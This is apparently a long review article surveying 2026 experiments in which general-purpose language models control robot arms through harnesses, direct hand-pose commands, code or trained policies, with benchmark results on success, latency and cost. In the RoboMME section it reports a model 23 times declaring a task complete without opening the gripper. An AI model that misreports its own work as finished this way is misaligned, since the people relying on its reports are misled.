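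In further tests with Gemini, Li and colleagues removed one kind of tool at a time and ran 30 simulated episodes each time. Success fell from 70% to 57% without depth measurement and to 40% without tracking. Gemini had never called the tracking tools in 180 episodes, but it still benefited from them because the harness updated the marked points automatically after each movement. Without these updates, every measurement became out of date as soon as something moved.

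More information did not always help. Gemini solved 61% of 18 cases when it received images from three earlier rounds as well as the current ones, compared with 83% when it had only the current images. Accurate measurements did not always lead to a better plan either. In one failed episode, the arm carried out only 26% and then 10% of the corrections Gemini requested. The tools showed that a plate was still 6.7 centimetres out of place, but Gemini kept requesting small corrections until it ran out of time.

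### What better software leaves unsolved

The largest experiment with a fixed model had a similar result. In StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), Astra attempted all 42 RoboDojo tasks over 6,300 episodes. With the Auriga harness it succeeded in 57.7% of episodes, compared with 22.5% with the harness Zhang and colleagues used in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. Auriga shows the model the planned path before the arm moves. During the movement, it checks whether each stage ended close enough to its target, and if not, it stops the arm and reports the error.

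StellarEdge AI also estimated how well Astra would do if the arm didn't limit it. In a modified simulation, the model could move an object along a path it chose without touching it, but the object still stopped if it hit something. The team compared all three set-ups on 210 episodes.

| Set-up, all with Astra | Success |
|---|---|
| Earlier harness | 22.5% |
| Auriga | 59.2% |
| Objects move without the arm | 76.2% |

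By this estimate, Auriga removed about two-thirds of the losses that came from moving the arm. The remaining 24% of episodes failed even without an arm, so they involved mistakes such as choosing the wrong object or the wrong place for it. Astra used a higher reasoning setting with Auriga than with the earlier harness, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The team had also improved Auriga over 13 rounds using failures on RoboDojo tasks, but added no code for individual tasks. Auriga reached 73.2% on RoboCasa365, a separate set of kitchen tasks, so it was also useful beyond the benchmark that guided its development.

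Some models get almost nothing from a good harness. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, scored zero with K1's measuring tools. After training on 107 successful Gemini episodes, it solved 44.2% of familiar tasks from new starting positions and 13.9% of unfamiliar tasks. In Agent as Policy, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each assembled two pairs of parts in all five trials, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three, Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. Training also helped in CaP-X, where a small Qwen model using the same functions stacked cubes with a real robot arm in 12% of trials before reinforcement learning and 76% afterwards. A human-written program succeeded in 84%.

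### Fixed tools or tools the agent can change

Most of these results favour giving the model more help. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo Harness*, argue that too much of it will limit robots in the long run. Their reasoning starts from the movements that each kind of interface allows:

$$M_{\text{skills}}\subseteq M_{\text{hand poses}}\subseteq M_{\text{joint commands}}.$$

Direct joint commands can produce every movement that ready-made skills can, and many that skills can't. The best result an agent could achieve with joint commands is therefore at least as good as the best with skills, but a model may not find it. In CaP-X, models with a single attempt did worse with low-level functions, even though those functions allowed more.

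Qu and colleagues accept that agents need tools, so they supply them as ordinary scripts that the agent can read, edit or bypass. When a tool returned nothing in one run, the agent read the script, fixed a faulty line in a helper function and ran the tool again. In another run, the agent grasped an object with the supplied tools, then wrote its own short program to lift it by commanding the joints.

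They also moved two existing sets of tools into their harness and tested them with the same model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The RoboDojo score hardly changed, from 31.4 to 30.8. On 50 RoboCasa365 episodes, success rose from 42% to 48%, a difference of three episodes. It reached 62% when the agent could take more turns. Letting the agent edit the tools thus did little or no harm, but these tests do not separate the benefit of editing from the effects of other changes in the harness.

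## Can a general-purpose model now move the arm itself?

A general-purpose model can now move the arm itself in slow tasks that need little precision. On several benchmarks in 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose every position of a robot's hand and did better than models trained specifically for such work. GPT-4 had already written open-loop hand trajectories in 2023. That year, most of the robotics industry instead trained models on recordings of robots at work.

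### Training a model to act

Google's PaLM-E could produce commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model turned them into movements. Google then removed the smaller model and trained the large one to output the movements itself, as Lee explains. The result was RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). RT-2 moved the arm a few inches, received a new camera image along with the same instruction, and moved the arm again. A simple task could take dozens of these rounds.

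RT-2 kept much of what the original model had learned from the web. In one test, researchers put a Coke can on a counter with framed photos of celebrities and asked the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she did not appear in any of its demonstrations. But RT-2 was slow. Its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second, according to Williams.

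Later VLAs produce a whole stretch of motion at once. The best known are π0 and its successor π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, a company that five former Google roboticists co-founded. π0 uses a method called flow matching. It starts with a sequence $A$ of random numbers, one set for each coming step of the motion. A neural network $v$, which also receives the camera images and the instruction $o$, then adjusts the sequence repeatedly until it resembles the motions in the training data:

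$$A \leftarrow A+\delta\,v(A,t,o),$$

where $t$ rises from 0 to 1 in small steps of $\delta$. π0.5 learned from a broader mix of robot data and other material, which Zhou and colleagues say improved its performance in unfamiliar places. A related kind of model, the world action model, also learns to predict what the cameras will show next.

These models depend on what their training data covered. If every demonstration showed an empty bowl, a VLA asked to put the red block in a bowl that already holds a mug may put the block on top of the mug. Some systems therefore place a reasoning model above the VLA. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, the reasoning model makes a plan and passes each step to the VLA in ordinary language. In Harness VLA, the reasoning model calls an unmodified VLA as one tool among several. Both systems resemble SayCan, except that the reasoning model can word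 its own instructions. It could detect the mug and tell the VLA to take it out first, though this works only if the VLA has learned something similar.

### One look, one movement

Direct control removes the VLA. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues used for Astra, each turn goes like this:

1. The software sends the model images from three cameras, the measured poses of the robot's two hands, and a text record of earlier turns.
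2. The model requests a new position, orientation or gripper setting for one hand or both.
3. The software checks the request and looks for a joint path, using inverse kinematics. If there is none, it returns an error, the arm stays still, and the model tries again with the same images.
4. Otherwise the arm moves, and the gripper opens or closes once the arm has arrived.
5. The software reports how far each hand ended up from its target and takes new images.

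The model can do this up to 100 times per attempt. It receives no depth measurements or exact object positions, so it has to judge distances from the images.

To get the mug out of the bowl, Astra might first locate it and request a position 10 centimetres above its rim, with the fingers open and pointing down. If the next image from the wrist camera shows that the fingers are a centimetre too far to the left, Astra corrects the position, lowers the hand and closes the gripper. It raises the mug by a centimetre and checks in a new image that the mug moved with the hand. Then it sets the mug on the table and repeats the process with the block. No one has written a "clear the bowl" function or an "empty bowl" precondition, and no VLA has been trained on the movement. But if Astra overlooks the mug or misjudges its height, no lower-level system will detect the error.

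In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) included the one-centimetre lift as an instruction in their prompt. People can still tell a model how to handle objects when it controls the arm directly.

### Blocks and puzzle pieces

In RoboCurve's tests on a real arm, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. It fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20, 机器之心 reports. With so few trials, the long-run success rates could be anywhere from about 76% to 99% for the block and from 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece, but the two ranges are still far apart. The puzzle piece has to be in the right place before it will drop in, which takes more precision than landing a block anywhere in a bowl.

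Other tests on real robots had similar results. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra reliably completed basic pick-and-place tasks, but succeeded in only 40% of all their real-robot trials without demonstrations and failed some tasks every time. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. On a task that required selecting the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When Astra instead chose among ready-made movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on an easier version of the task. Ready-made movements help a model much less if it can't see the objects being moved.

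### First place on RoboDojo

Small custom tests do not show how Astra compares with trained models. *RoboDojo* (Chen, 2026) introduced a common benchmark in July for testing robot policies in simulation and on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also work on the benchmark, ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%.

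| Success rate by type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.5% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 6.9% |

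Astra's lead depended on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. The gaps on individual tasks are larger. Astra aligned blocks correctly in half its attempts and arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60%, while no trained policy reached 5% on either task. But the best trained policies built a tower in 79% of attempts and inserted tubes in 59%, where Astra managed 2% and 0%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

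Astra and the trained policies also received different help. Astra's prompt described each task, and the trained policies were not rerun with that text. However, some of those policories, including the version of π0.5 released for the benchmark, had trained on RoboDojo's own tasks. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful demonstration, its overall success rate fell.

Astra's first place was brief, as Williams noted on 1 October. Since then language models have moved ahead again on a wider measure. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index that combines results from many robot benchmarks into ratings, much like those of chess players. The odds that one system outscores another on the same benchmark are

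$$10^{(R_1-R_2)/400},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their ratings. On 23 November GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051 and π0 about 1250, which gives odds of roughly 100 to 1. Language models held the first two places. Most of the recent gain came from coding agents, so it is only partly evidence about direct control. And on the hardest tasks that RoboDojo runs on real robots, the best language model finished just one in ten.

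### Remembering a whole episode

Astra's best large-scale result comes from RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone. The robot may have to count its own movements, follow a hidden object as containers change places, or copy a motion from a video. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, a Harvard team kept the entire episode in Astra's context, with a camera frame for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. Astra chose each hand position, and the benchmark's motion planner moved the arm there.

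Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92.1%. The best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. People had scored 90.5%, too close to Astra's result to say which is better, and their job was easier because they only chose skills for an ideal planner to carry out. The Harvard team acknowledges that it adjusted its set-up on the same episodes it used for the final score, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

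Two tasks accounted for 46 of the 63 failures. In one, a cube slides back and forth and the robot must press a button to stop it on a target. Astra succeeded in 54% of these episodes. In 12 of the 23 failures it touched the button by accident while moving the fingers closer, and in the other 11 it pressed too late. In the second task, the robot has to move a cube the way a video shows. Astra usually recognised that it had to push the cube instead of lifting it, but 23 times it declared the task complete without opening the gripper, a step the benchmark required.

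Astra had scored only 38.7% on RoboDojo's memory tasks, where it saw images from just the last two turns. The longer record probably helped on RoboMME, but the tasks differ, so the two scores don't measure how much. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a small direct test in which the robot put blocks into a box in all four layouts with its full history and in two without it. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

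### Alone or with a trained policy

Trained policies and general models often fail at different tasks, so combining them should help. Yao and colleagues tested this on EBench, a simulated benchmark with 26 household, shop and factory tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels. They ran Astra alone and with each of two trained policies: π0.5, which had trained on 6,600 demonstrations for this benchmark, and InternW0-Δ, a world action model. Each set-up ran for 510 episodes. All the systems had the same cameras. Astra also received a description of each task, based on one training episode.

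| Set-up | All tasks | Mobile tasks | Tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 41.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| InternW0-Δ alone | 49.2% | 55.0% | 33.6% |
| Astra alone | 46.7% | 56.6% | 20.0% |
| Astra with π0.5 | 53.0% | 61.0% | 31.4% |
| Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| OpenWAM-α, the best trained policy, alone | 55.3% | 60.2% | 42.1% |

Astra alone succeeded in 73.2% of short tasks, more than any trained policy in the comparison, but in only 27.3% of long ones. Both combinations did better overall than either of their parts. The better combination only matched OpenWAM-α, since the 0.7-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful here.

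The combined systems also did not make full use of their abilities. Astra handed most of the movement to the trained policy, even on tasks where that policy rarely succeeded alone. The policy always received the instruction for the whole task, so Astra could not instruct it to do only the next step. When Astra took back control while the robot was holding an object, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, and the object fell.

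*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by the Galbot Team, combined the two differently. π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of motion, and Astra either lets the robot carry out up to 15 of them or replaces them with its own short correction. Each test below covered ten simulated tasks, with five trials per task.

| Test | Measure | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
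|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, two arms | Success | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, one arm | Success | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Hands with fingers | Score out of 100 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

(The 15.7% comes from published results, which the team adjusted to the same mix of tasks.)

On RoboDojo, 85.6% of the steps in the combined runs came from π0.5, so Astra raised the success rate by intervening in a small part of the motion. The combination folded clothes and put bottles in a bin much more reliably than Astra alone. But Astra alone was better at sorting objects by a spoken or written description, where the hard part is choosing the right object.

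The result is different on RoboLab because π0.5 had no training on those tasks, most of which are simple pick-and-place. Astra could already do nearly all of them, and reviewing π0.5's poor suggestions gave it no advantage. A trained policy therefore helps a general-purpose model when its training fits the job, but can slightly hinder it otherwise.

### Too slow to balance

Nearly all these scores leave out the time the model takes to respond. On RoboMME, Astra needed 18.3 seconds per call and 9.5 calls per episode, or almost three minutes, and the simulator paused during every call, as in the Galbot study. The sliding cube, which would have kept moving on a real table, therefore stopped while Astra computed when to press the button. Even so, Astra failed almost half the time.

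| System | Decisions or commands per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME | About 0.05 |
| RT-2, largest version | 1–3 |
| A walking four-legged robot, in a test with Astra | 50 |
| Generalist's assembly model | 100 |
| The fast policy in Figure AI's Helix | 200 |

Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes the company's model copying small Lego structures that a person has built. This takes sub-millimetre precision, and the robot has to press each brick down at the right moment. 机器之心 mentions a test with a four-legged robot that lasted only five seconds because Astra could not keep up.

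Balance shows why the rate matters. Treat an upright robot as a weight at height $l$ above the point where it touches the floor. If it leans by a small angle $\theta_0$ and nothing corrects it, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\!\big(t\sqrt{g/l}\,\big),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a weight one metre up, a lean of one degree becomes about 11 degrees within a second. A model that answers after 18 seconds is giving advice to a robot on the floor.

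A general model can still direct a walking robot if a faster controller keeps the robot upright. Anthropic tested earlier models and concluded that they could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. In the Galbot study, Astra used pretrained whole-body controllers and did better than the published baselines on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. It also followed spoken-style directions through simulated buildings in 92% of 50 episodes, without a learned policy to suggest the route. Navigation suits a slow model because a wheeled robot can stop and wait for the next command.

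A program can also react without waiting for the model, as in Code as Policies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested coding agents on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each agent practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks. It played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

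### Contact, insertion and fingers

More thinking time would not solve everything. With no limit on its thinking time, Astra alone succeeded in 11.3% of attempts at EBench tasks that needed high precision and contact. Adding a trained policy did not solve these tasks either. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark around exact alignment and combined turning and shifting. They kept the instructions simple so that understanding them would not be the obstacle, and Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time.

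Some of the difficulty comes from relying on cameras, because a hand holding a tube against a hole hides the point of contact. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, added sensors to both fingertips of a simulated gripper to show where and how deeply an object presses into a soft surface. Without the sensors, Astra kept pushing down, pulling back and trying again at nearly the same angle. With them, it tried different directions and adjusted the tube until it slid in. The success rate rose from 31% to 99%, which is strong evidence that missing information, and not just clumsy planning, had caused the failures.

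This result took more preparation than an ordinary zero-shot run. For each task, a separate run of Astra had already analyzed 40 expert demonstrations and written advice on what to do when something blocks the way. Insertion tasks also vary widely in difficulty. In RoboMME's insertion episodes, Astra inserted the peg 92% of the time using cameras alone.

A hint in the prompt is sometimes enough to correct how a model moves the robot. In the RoboColiseum tests that Wallstreetcn describes, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed in the prompt to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. All four frontier models in those tests were better than the specialised policies at following instructions and judging space, but worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at physical work such as opening doors and pouring.

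Moving an object within the hand is harder still, because several fingers have to change their contacts while the others keep the object from falling. The Galbot Team compared Astra with controllers trained by reinforcement learning for each such task, starting from identical positions, and Astra did worse. Astra had trouble even picking objects up with fingers. Closing all the fingers at once sometimes pushed the object away, and a two-finger grip could be too weak to hold it.

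### Tokens and money

Astra's 800 RoboMME episodes cost $309 in model use, or $0.39 each. Toloka's real two-armed robot cost about $5 per episode. Playground estimates that the best language model needs about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens for each of RoboDojo's hardest real tasks that it completes. (Tokens are the units of text or image data that a model processes and that providers charge for.) This high figure is mainly the price of failure. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a completed task costs

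$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

If one attempt in ten succeeds, $115 per completed task works out to about $11.50 per attempt. A higher success rate would lower the cost per completed task even if the model became no cheaper to run.

A trained policy also reduces token use. For the 50 RoboDojo trials, the Galbot Team used 1.132 billion tokens when Astra worked alone and 624.8 million when it reviewed π0.5's suggestions, or about 87 million and 26 million per successful trial. The reduction would have been larger if Astra had reviewed fewer proposals that it left unchanged. On EBench, the combination cut the number of tokens used per success by more than half.

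Better feedback can also save time. In one RoboColiseum test, the full system averaged 32.5 minutes per task. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, it averaged 58.3 minutes and the model made twice as many decisions.

### Whether general models will take over

Roboticists disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible to have one large model" that both reasons well and acts well. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, does not expect Astra to "just take over everything". Shen points out that it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Haoxiang You at Yale said the results had "kind of shocked people" but that Astra was currently "not very useful".

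Playground forecasts that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest real tasks within a year, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The first forecast extrapolates a year ahead from less than three months of data, so it is weak evidence that trained policies will disappear.

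Faster models would answer part of Shen's objection, but speed is only part of the problem. In the paused simulators, Astra had all the time it needed and still did badly at precise work, where policies trained on demonstrations often did better. Chong Zhang's prediction also allows for a model trained on robot data. An AI company could train a frontier model this way, as Google did with the much weaker model behind RT-2.

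## What have newer models themselves contributed?

Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on RoboDojo using the same robot interface. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% and failed every trial that tested precision, long sequences or changed scenes. DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model, was tested in fewer trials and succeeded in 1.9% of them.

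The low scores apply only to direct control. Models older than GPT-5.5 solved many of the CaP-X tasks by writing programs that called ready-made functions. A newer model's contribution therefore depends on how much of the job the interface leaves to the model.

### Twelve models, several kinds of control

In July 2026, two months before Astra's release, Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies, including six versions of Claude. They wrote one prompt for each control method and used it for every model. The models' combined scores, averaged over robots and tasks, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

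Progress in direct control was uneven. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, each model commanded the robot hand's movements and received new images and force readings after each one. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4 or 4.1. Mythos Preview touched and grasped less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

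Gains were steadier when a trained policy handled the details of movement. In one test, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but none did as well as MolmoAct by itself. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced too many good suggestions.

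The team then made three tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct's suggestions about as often as before, while Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed fewer. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. Newer models were apparently better at recognising when MolmoAct was wrong, although each model made only 36 attempts.

Much of the improvement came from using feedback. The tests included classic exercises, such as balancing a pendulum, and a pinball-like game the team invented so that no model could know it from training. Nearly all models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but newer ones improved much more when they tried again. The models seemed to learn mainly from the last few steps. When the team deleted most of the older history during the arm tasks, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. On a short hallway course without a camera, Mythos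 Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished, even after twenty practice runs.

### A robot dog, ten months apart

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Only one team could use Claude, and that team finished in about half the time. Anthropic had first tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the task alone, but it could not connect to the robot.

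*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the tasks with Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks both teams had finished |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

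Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the faster team and wrote about a tenth as much code. However, the tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the camera and writing a program to detect the ball, and none required the model to control the robot's joints. In the final task, the model moved the robot dog behind the ball but could not push the ball back to the start with enough control.

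Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in language models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train Claude for robotics. But they ran Opus 4.7 in the agent shell Claude Code at its highest reasoning setting and did not test Opus 4.1 in the same set-up, so the shell may also have contributed. Merler and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison of models writing robot software. Their coding agents' score on 16 simulated environments rose from 56% to 95% when Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

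### The same models in different shells

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a much larger comparison. It collected 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots and tested eight agents, each a model in a particular shell, on 456 hard ones. In the standard setting, the agent receives camera images, depth measurements and joint readings, and the simulation pauses while the model computes. Most tasks don't let the agent start over. The agent can command the robot directly, write a program or train a policy.

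Success rates ranged from 2.4% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 33.6% for Astra. The team also ran the three strongest models in other shells. Bold figures in the table come from the main test.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | **34%** | 22% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | **25%** | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | **24%** | – |
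| Kimi 3.1 Pro | – | **10%** | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | **6%** | – |
| Qwen3.8 Max | – | **4%** | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | – | **3%** |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | – | **2%** | – | – |

Within Claude Code alone, success ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the model. Changing the shell shifted Astra's success rate by up to 12 percentage points and Opus's by almost nothing. But the shell could still change which of the best models came first, since Astra led in Codex and came third in Claude Code.

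Part of Astra's drop may come from the adapter that translated between Claude Code and OpenAI's service. Google's own shell, Antigravity CLI, ended the session whenever a content filter blocked Gemini's reply, which may have lowered Argon's score there. Each agent had only one attempt per task. The team had also removed tasks that a smaller OpenAI model could solve, which may have put Astra at a disadvantage.

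The five weaker agents failed before the robot made contact in 9.1% to 18.5% of the task stages that required it, compared with 2.7% to 3.7% for the three strongest. The strongest models also differed in which tasks they solved. For example, Astra failed a task that required moving a white mug to the centre of a table. Argon worked out from depth images that the mug was too wide for the gripper, so it gripped the mug's wall at the rim, with one finger inside. Argon and Opus together solved 64 tasks that Astra did not, though some of these differences would probably disappear with repeated attempts.

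A capable agent can sometimes make the controller it lacks. In a simulated soccer match between humanoid robots, most agents that had a graphics processor and a training library used them to train a walking policy. Astra won 10–8 with a policy it trained. Without those resources, it wrote the walking motion by hand and lost 3–13. No agent won under the standard rules without a policy it had trained. However, this was a single task, and the versions with and without those resources differed in several ways.

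### Seeing everything and undoing mistakes

For 391 of the tasks, the exam also has a privileged setting. The agent can read the simulator's full state, practise without limit and then submit a finished motion. Astra solved 77% of these tasks in the privileged setting and 30% in the standard one. Wang and colleagues then added two of the missing advantages to the ordinary interface, with the model and shell unchanged. (These runs start from 28% because 50 of the tasks ran in real time.)

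| What Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Both | 68% |
| Privileged setting | 77% |

Saved states let Astra return to the moment before a difficult step and repeat only that step, which accounted for two-thirds of its successes in the run with resets. The table shows that an agent tested with full access to a simulator can look more than twice as capable as the same agent working through a robot's sensors. It does not show what better software could achieve on hardware, because a real robot cannot return to an earlier state after breaking a mug.

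### From 43% to 90% with one model

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, changed the interface one part at a time. They ran Astra on 20 simulated RoboLab tasks, three times each, and after each experiment kept the best setting for the next. The main improvements were:

| Set-up, each row adding to the one above | Success |
|---|---|
| Joint angles as output, 15 control steps per answer, small images | 43.3% |
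| Hand positions as output, 8 control steps per answer | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning setting | 65.0% |
| Images of 640 × 360 pixels, not 224 × 126 | 83.3% |
| Option to send several actions in one answer | 90.0% |
| A VLA proposes each action and Astra refines it | 96.7% |

At the 58.3% stage, the team also replaced Astra with two other OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40.0% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 38.3%, so changing the model lowered the success rate by about 20 points. In the earlier steps, the team had chosen settings that suited Astra, and the other models might have done better with different ones.

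Success on the 20 tasks rose from 43.3% to 90.0%, and the interface accounts for about 40 of those 47 percentage points. The rest came from the higher reasoning setting, which changes how the model runs. Even 40 is probably too high, because choosing the best of several settings on the same 20 tasks favours settings that scored well by chance. On all 120 RoboLab tasks, the final system succeeded 83.3% of the time. If it kept its score on the original 20, it averaged about 82% on the other 100, so most of the gain carried over. On a real arm it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for the starting set-up.

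### Locating the target

Wu and colleagues suspected that Astra was good at these tasks because it could work out where things are, and that it did not need detailed knowledge of how an arm moves. When they took away the inverse kinematics software, so that Astra had to calculate joint angles itself, success fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. When Astra had to specify every step of a short motion instead of only the target, success fell from 58.3% to 40.0%. Success was slightly higher when Astra named the hand's final destination (50.0%) than when it named a series of nearby positions (43.3% or 45.0%, depending on how it expressed them).

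The team also asked Astra for the three-dimensional position of each task's target object and compared the answer with the true position.

| Condition | Average error |
|---|---|
| Medium reasoning | 14.1 cm |
| High reasoning | 10.7 cm |
| Highest reasoning | 9.1 cm |
| Highest reasoning, smallest images | 14.1 cm |
| Highest reasoning, after moving the hand closer | 7.2 cm |

An error of nine centimetres, about the width of a mug, is far too large for a single grasp made without visual feedback. Astra succeeded because it could look again. It typically moved near the object, missed the first grasp and then corrected the position. In failed grasps, the gripper was 11 centimetres from the target on average, close to the size of the errors in Astra's estimates.

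This is good evidence that Astra is better at choosing targets than at generating joint motions, but weaker evidence that locating targets explains most of its success. High reasoning gave more accurate positions than medium reasoning but a lower success rate, 51.7% compared with 58.3%. The *Embodied First Exam* also suggests that position is only part of the problem. When given the exact object states, Astra solved 21% of its failures at steps that needed precision, hardly more than the 19% it solved in a run without them. At less precise steps, the figures were 34% and 14%.

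Another November study seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran more than 470,000 simulated trials and concluded that even frontier models fail when they predict hand poses directly. Claude Opus 5.5 with high reasoning still did much worse when predicting poses than a model that gave instructions to a VLA. But the experiment did not include Astra, which had done very well on one of the same benchmarks, RoboMME, by choosing hand positions. The disagreement is probably about particular models and interfaces. Both teams found that models do better when other software works out the detailed motion.

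### Help that newer models can use

In the CaP-X experiments of early 2026, coding models did worse with camera images added than with text alone. When Berman and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions, older Claude models improved but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were getting information from the images that the descriptions left out. By November, larger images raised Astra's success rate in *Embo-Harness* from 65.0% to 83.3%, while removing the wrist camera lowered it from 65.0% to 30.0%. The three experiments used different tasks, but all are consistent with newer models reading images better.

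Advice in words did not help Astra in the same way. The model succeeded in 61.7% of runs with a separate planning step and 60.0% with twelve written reminders based on earlier failures, compared with 65.0% with neither. These differences of two and three runs out of 60 are too small to show that plans or reminders do harm. The results suggest that Astra already had most of the information in the reminders, such as to grasp an object near its centre. The planning step and the reminders also made the runs slower.

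A less capable model may still need such structure. Lai and colleagues compared ordinary Python code with fixed templates that the model fills in. Templates helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest of the three models tested, but usually lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. An interface that suits one generation of models can therefore limit the performance of the next.

Even strong models benefit from some simple tools. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor that reported the name and distance of whatever they placed it on in the camera image. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines, which show similar information across the whole image, made little difference.

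*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) varied both the model and the interface, using a simulated version of the cheap arm from the Golden Gate Bridge video. Each figure below comes from the same set of 60 episodes. In the last column, the model writes code but leaves the grasping to a trained policy. That policy alone succeeded in 53% of episodes.

| Model | Direct control | Writes code | Writes code, policy grasps |
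|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35% | 67% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 30% | 65% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | – | – | 55% |

Sol's lead over DeepSeek shrank when the policy did the grasping:

$$(85-65)-(67-30)=-17\ \text{points}.$$

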